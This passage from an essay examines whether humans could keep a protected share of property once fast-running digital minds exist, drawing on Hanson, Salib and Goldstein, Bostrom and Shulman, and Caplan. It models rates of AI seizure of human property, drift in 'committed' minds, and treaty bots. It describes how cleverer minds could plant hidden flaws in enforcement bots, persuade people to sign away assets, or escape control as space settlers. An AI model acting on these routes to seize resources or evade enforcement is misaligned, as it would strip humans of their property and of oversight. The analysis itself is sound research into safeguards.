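If humans are certain to lose, p is zero and the right-hand side is d. Digital minds then gain nothing by seizing a share that is smaller than what the seizure would destroy. A 0.01% share is safe unless they can take it with almost no damage, but a 10% share is safe only if taking it would destroy at least a tenth of everything.

Some seizures, however, would destroy almost nothing. Deleting humans from a register of shareholders, for example, does no physical damage. Salib and Goldstein mention that humans could build a "dead hand", a system that automatically destroys valuable resources if AIs take over. AIs would then gain less from a seizure, but a false alarm could destroy resources that humans need to live.

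Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion to the law review article, accepts that AIs with property rights might consume half of all resources. Humans would still gain once free AI labour had made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The article proposes taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them, to address inequality. But that works only while humans, or minds that sympathise with them, control the tax system.

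### Taking from humans alone

Hanson's argument depends on digital owners seeing an attack on human property as a threat to their own. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they may not. He expects AIs that own property to end up with all the capital even if they respect human property rights. If human wealth shrank too slowly for them, he suggests, AIs might jointly seize it while still respecting one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups with great wealth but little power.

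England's monasteries are one example. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed them and took their land, then sold much of it to nobles, gentry and merchants. Most other landowners did not see this as a threat to their own estates, and many were glad to buy. Even Mary I, who restored Catholicism in the 1550s, let the buyers keep what they had bought. Many of the monks received pensions, so a guaranteed minimum replaced the monasteries' large share.

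Salib and Goldstein cite a case that supports Hanson, in which the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants whose ancestors had converted from Judaism. Anyone who had lent money to these merchants could not get it back, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The merchants' assets were harder to separate from other people's than monastic land was, because their debts were part of their lenders' wealth.

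Humans would be safer if digital minds lost money whenever humans did. Human loans to digital minds would have the opposite effect, because borrowers benefit when their creditors disappear. It would help more if humans owed money to digital lenders, or if both populations held shares in the same trusts, though debts also give lenders a claim on human assets. A register of the protected class would give anyone planning to take from humans alone a complete list of targets.

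Digital minds might be able to take the human share legally, by taxing away the value of human property or persuading people to sign it over. If each person had a 1% chance a year of agreeing to a ruinous contract, about 40% would have done so after 50 years. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people should deal with highly persuasive AIs only through special interfaces or with the help of a "guardian" AI. The guardian would have to be about as capable as the persuaders, and humans would need to be sure that the persuaders had not built it. A ban on selling the reserved assets would protect individuals from such contracts, but persuaders could then target the voters and trustees who could lift it.

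In a second post on Econlib, Caplan expects people to choose humble, robot-like workers to emulate, and he thinks humans will stay in charge of politics and business as long as AIs have that kind of mind. Docility makes a rebellion less likely, but it also makes it easier for whoever commands the workers to seize other people's property, because the workers won't refuse the order. To prevent a coup, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that several groups in society jointly supervise and control any AI security force.

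### Five seizures a year

If ems have more ordinary human minds, Caplan thinks they will probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans who live alongside them. Ems would experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Caplan calculates that if each em generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in any calendar year is about 40%, which implies about 100 em generations a year (1 − 0.995^100 is 39%). At that rate, human property has less than a 1% chance of lasting ten years. He expects the risk to grow, because within a few generations ems would develop a separate identity and social circles that excluded humans.

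The same problem arises if we count years instead of generations. Suppose seizures of property happen at random, on average once every 200 subjective years. If the minds run 1,000 times as fast as humans, humans face five seizures in each calendar year. Let s be the speed of the minds relative to humans and G the average number of subjective years between seizures. Then

chance of no seizure in T calendar years = exp(−sT / G)

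For a 90% chance of keeping the share for 50 calendar years, G must be about 475 times s.

| Speed relative to humans | Seizures per calendar year, at one per 200 subjective years | Chance of none in 50 calendar years | Average gap needed for a 90% chance, in subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 78% | 475 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 8% | 4,750 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 in 70 billion | 47,500 |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 10^-109 | 475,000 |

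No institution's record could reassure us about a period of 475,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed. Humans would also be slow to notice trouble. During eight hours of human sleep, digital minds running 1,000 times as fast as human ones would have the equivalent of 11 months to organise.

But the risk may not rise in proportion to subjective time. Digital minds could decide to alter a share register and do it at the speed of software. But they would need machines to seize farmland, and machines take calendar time to build and move. Caplan himself argues that zoning laws, scarce resources and many other bottlenecks would stop an em economy from doubling every month, and similar bottlenecks would delay an army.

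Even a weak link between the risk of seizure and subjective time would be dangerous. If 1% of the risk speeds up a thousandfold and the rest keeps to calendar time, seizures happen about 11 times as often as at human speed, and the chance of getting through 50 years without one falls from 78% to 6%. If only 0.1% of the risk speeds up, the chance falls to 61%.

Subjective years may also be a poor measure of political change. In human societies, opinions change partly because older people die and younger ones replace them, but a digital mind that did not age might keep the same politics for a thousand years. Operators might restart a worker from the same stored state every morning. Its copies could then do a million years of work in total, but none would remember more than a day of it, so they would have little time to plan a revolt. Caplan's fear of a separate em identity applies mainly to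 minds that keep their memories and shape their successors.

Seizures are also not independent events. A society where property is secure this year will probably keep it secure next year, and we do not know in advance how secure property will be in a digital society. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a digital society never seizes human property and a 50% chance that it does so five times a year on average. The chance that humans keep their share for 50 years is then 50%, almost exactly the same as for two years.

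Modest improvements are therefore nearly useless when digital minds run fast. Reducing the rate from five seizures a year to 2.5 would raise the chance of getting through a year without one from 0.7% to 8%. Humans would need either an arrangement that almost never fails or some way to keep powerful minds running slowly.

### A majority committed to the agreement

One possible way to enforce a human share, proposed by Shulman and Bostrom, is to create a supermajority of contented digital minds that would support it and design their successors to do the same. Apart from the ethics of designing loyal minds, the plan has practical advantages. Designers could test one such mind for years before copying it. Because exact copies start with the same motives as the original, the tests would provide evidence about all of them, which is not true of tests on one human recruit. The copies could vote and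 also work as judges, auditors and guards at power stations.

Copies also share weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological vulnerabilities, which an attacker could exploit in the whole "copy clan". Someone who stole one copy could try a million arguments on it, resetting it after each failure. If one worked, they could use it on all the other copies. Several unrelated designs would be safer than one, although designs trained on the same data might still share flaws.

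The commitment could also drift as new designs replaced old ones. Suppose the minds run 1,000 times as fast as humans and introduce a new design every subjective year, with a 99.9% chance each time of passing on the commitment intact. The commitment would then have a 37% chance of surviving one calendar year. For a 90% chance of surviving 50 calendar years, the failure rate could be no higher than about one in 475,000 designs, the same figure as for seizures.

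Gradual drift in digital minds' commitment to humans might be harder to catch than outright failure. Over successive designs, a wish for humans to prosper could become a wish for them to have what they need, and then a wish for them not to suffer, without any step looking like a betrayal. Designers could guard against this by asking a saved copy of the original mind to approve each one, but the original would eventually be unable to understand the new designs. If designers never replaced the original, its commitment would not drift, but it would become obsolete and have to guard the human share against much more capable minds.

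Competition could also reduce a committed majority to a minority. Suppose committed minds start with 99% of all wealth and everyone can earn a 30% annual return. If only the committed minds support humans, and this takes 10% of their income, their wealth grows at 27% a year and they lose their majority after about 200 years. If it takes 0.01%, they keep their majority for about 200,000 years. A compulsory levy on all digital minds would remove this disadvantage.

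Votes could shift much faster than wealth. If uncommitted minds were 1% of the population and doubled every month while the rest stayed constant, they would be a majority in seven months. A committed majority is therefore secure only if it can stop other people from copying minds without limit.

### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build to enforce their agreement. A treaty bot could apply terms that require judgement, such as a promise not to tax away the value of human-owned land, whereas an ordinary computer program could only follow exact rules. For many purposes, the bot would need to be at least as intelligent as a human.

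Both sides could build the treaty bot together and make it transparent, so that each could check how it worked. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find, such as an instruction to ignore violations after a certain date. The more capable side has a large advantage here, because a single undetected flaw may be enough. If it plants ten flaws and human inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each, there is a 65% chance that they miss at least one.

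Alternatively, the less capable side could design the treaty bot and the more capable side could inspect it. Humans would then not have to find flaws planted by cleverer minds. But Bostrom and Shulman note that this fails if the weaker side cannot build a good enough bot. Humans might build one that was perfectly loyal but easy to fool. As digital minds improved, humans would become less able both to build an adequate treaty bot and to inspect one.

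A treaty bot would also need some power. If it could only report violations, humans would still depend on somebody else to act on the reports. A bot that controlled payments or electricity could punish offenders, but a fault could cut off millions of innocent people. To defeat a digital majority, it would need to command more force than anyone else, and nobody could then correct it if it misread the treaty. Upgrading treaty bots would risk drift from their purpose, but without upgrades they would fall behind as everyone else improved.

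Digital minds might have their own reasons to want a treaty bot that works. Salib and Goldstein describe the "Thucydides Trap", in which a stronger side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Humans could be in that position when digital minds first appear, and might ban or delete them out of fear of what their successors would do. If a treaty bot let the first digital minds reliably bind their successors, humans would have less reason to attack. But digital minds would gain even more from a bot that had a hidden flaw but that humans trusted.

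Humans could also build an enforcement bot on their own, while AI systems are still weak enough to control. Bostrom and Shulman think trust is easier inside one group, because its members may have confidence in all the developers. Digital minds would have no such confidence, so they might see a powerful bot as a weapon aimed at them.

### Settlers who never signed

An agreement does not bind people who leave before it takes effect. Suppose its signatories hold 99.9% of all resources and grow them by 3% a year, while a group of settlers in space holds the other 0.1% and grows it by 30%. The settlers would match the signatories' resources after about 30 years and have a hundred times as much after about 50. They could then easily take the Earth, though they might have little interest in it.

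Probes travelling near the speed of light would be difficult to catch. If one leaves at 99% of the speed of light and another follows a year later at 99.9%, the second needs about 110 years to catch up, by which time both are more than 100 light-years from home. The first may have stopped somewhere before then and begun to build.

Humans who owned distant stars would have even less control over them. Mowshowitz asks how anyone would collect a tax on a galaxy, or in what sense somebody would own one. Light from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, so an owner here would learn of a theft that long after it happened. Nobody on Earth could enforce such a claim. Forethought's nightwatchmen, in effect treaty bots for space, might be able to, but they would have to be on the first self-copying probe and every later one.

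### What must exist before humans lose their bargaining power

Humans can demand safeguards while digital minds depend on them for chips, electricity or legal recognition. That period could be short. In the earlier illustration with monthly doubling, digital minds go from 1% of the population to a majority in under seven months. If a treaty bot took five years to design and test, humans would have to start work on it long before digital minds were a noticeable minority.

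Limits on copying have to come first, because both Salib and Goldstein's trade and a committed majority depend on them. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs property and contract rights but no right to reproduce without oversight, since a sudden increase in numbers might change what each side could gain from war. For similar reasons, they would also withhold rights to self-improvement and full privacy. Enforcing limits on copying requires a register of the hardware that can run digital minds and inspectors who can examine it. Once large numbers of unregistered machines exist, nobody can be sure of finding them all.

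Joint control of automated police and armies is nearly as urgent. If one company or government has sole command of them, it can cancel every other safeguard in a day. Rules for self-copying spacecraft can wait a little longer, but they must be in force before the first one is launched.

Digital minds should also get secure property rights early, under the same courts as humans. They would then have something to lose if the legal system collapsed, and Hanson's argument would start to apply to them. If they had to take their rights by force, they would have no reason to think the old property law protected them.

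Humans should keep physical control of some farmland, water and power stations, and be able to run them without digital help. This would not defeat a determined attack, but people who could feed themselves would have time to respond if somebody stopped their payments or changed a register. They would not have to immediately accept whatever terms they were offered.

Treaty bots are the hardest safeguard to time. A useful one may require AI of at least human level, in which case humans could not finish it much before digital minds of similar ability exist. But once digital minds are far more capable than humans, humans can no longer check the bot. Slowing the copying of digital minds and limiting their speed would both lengthen the period between these two points. During a five-year test, digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed would have 5,000 subjective years to look for flaws, compared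 with 50 at ten times human speed.
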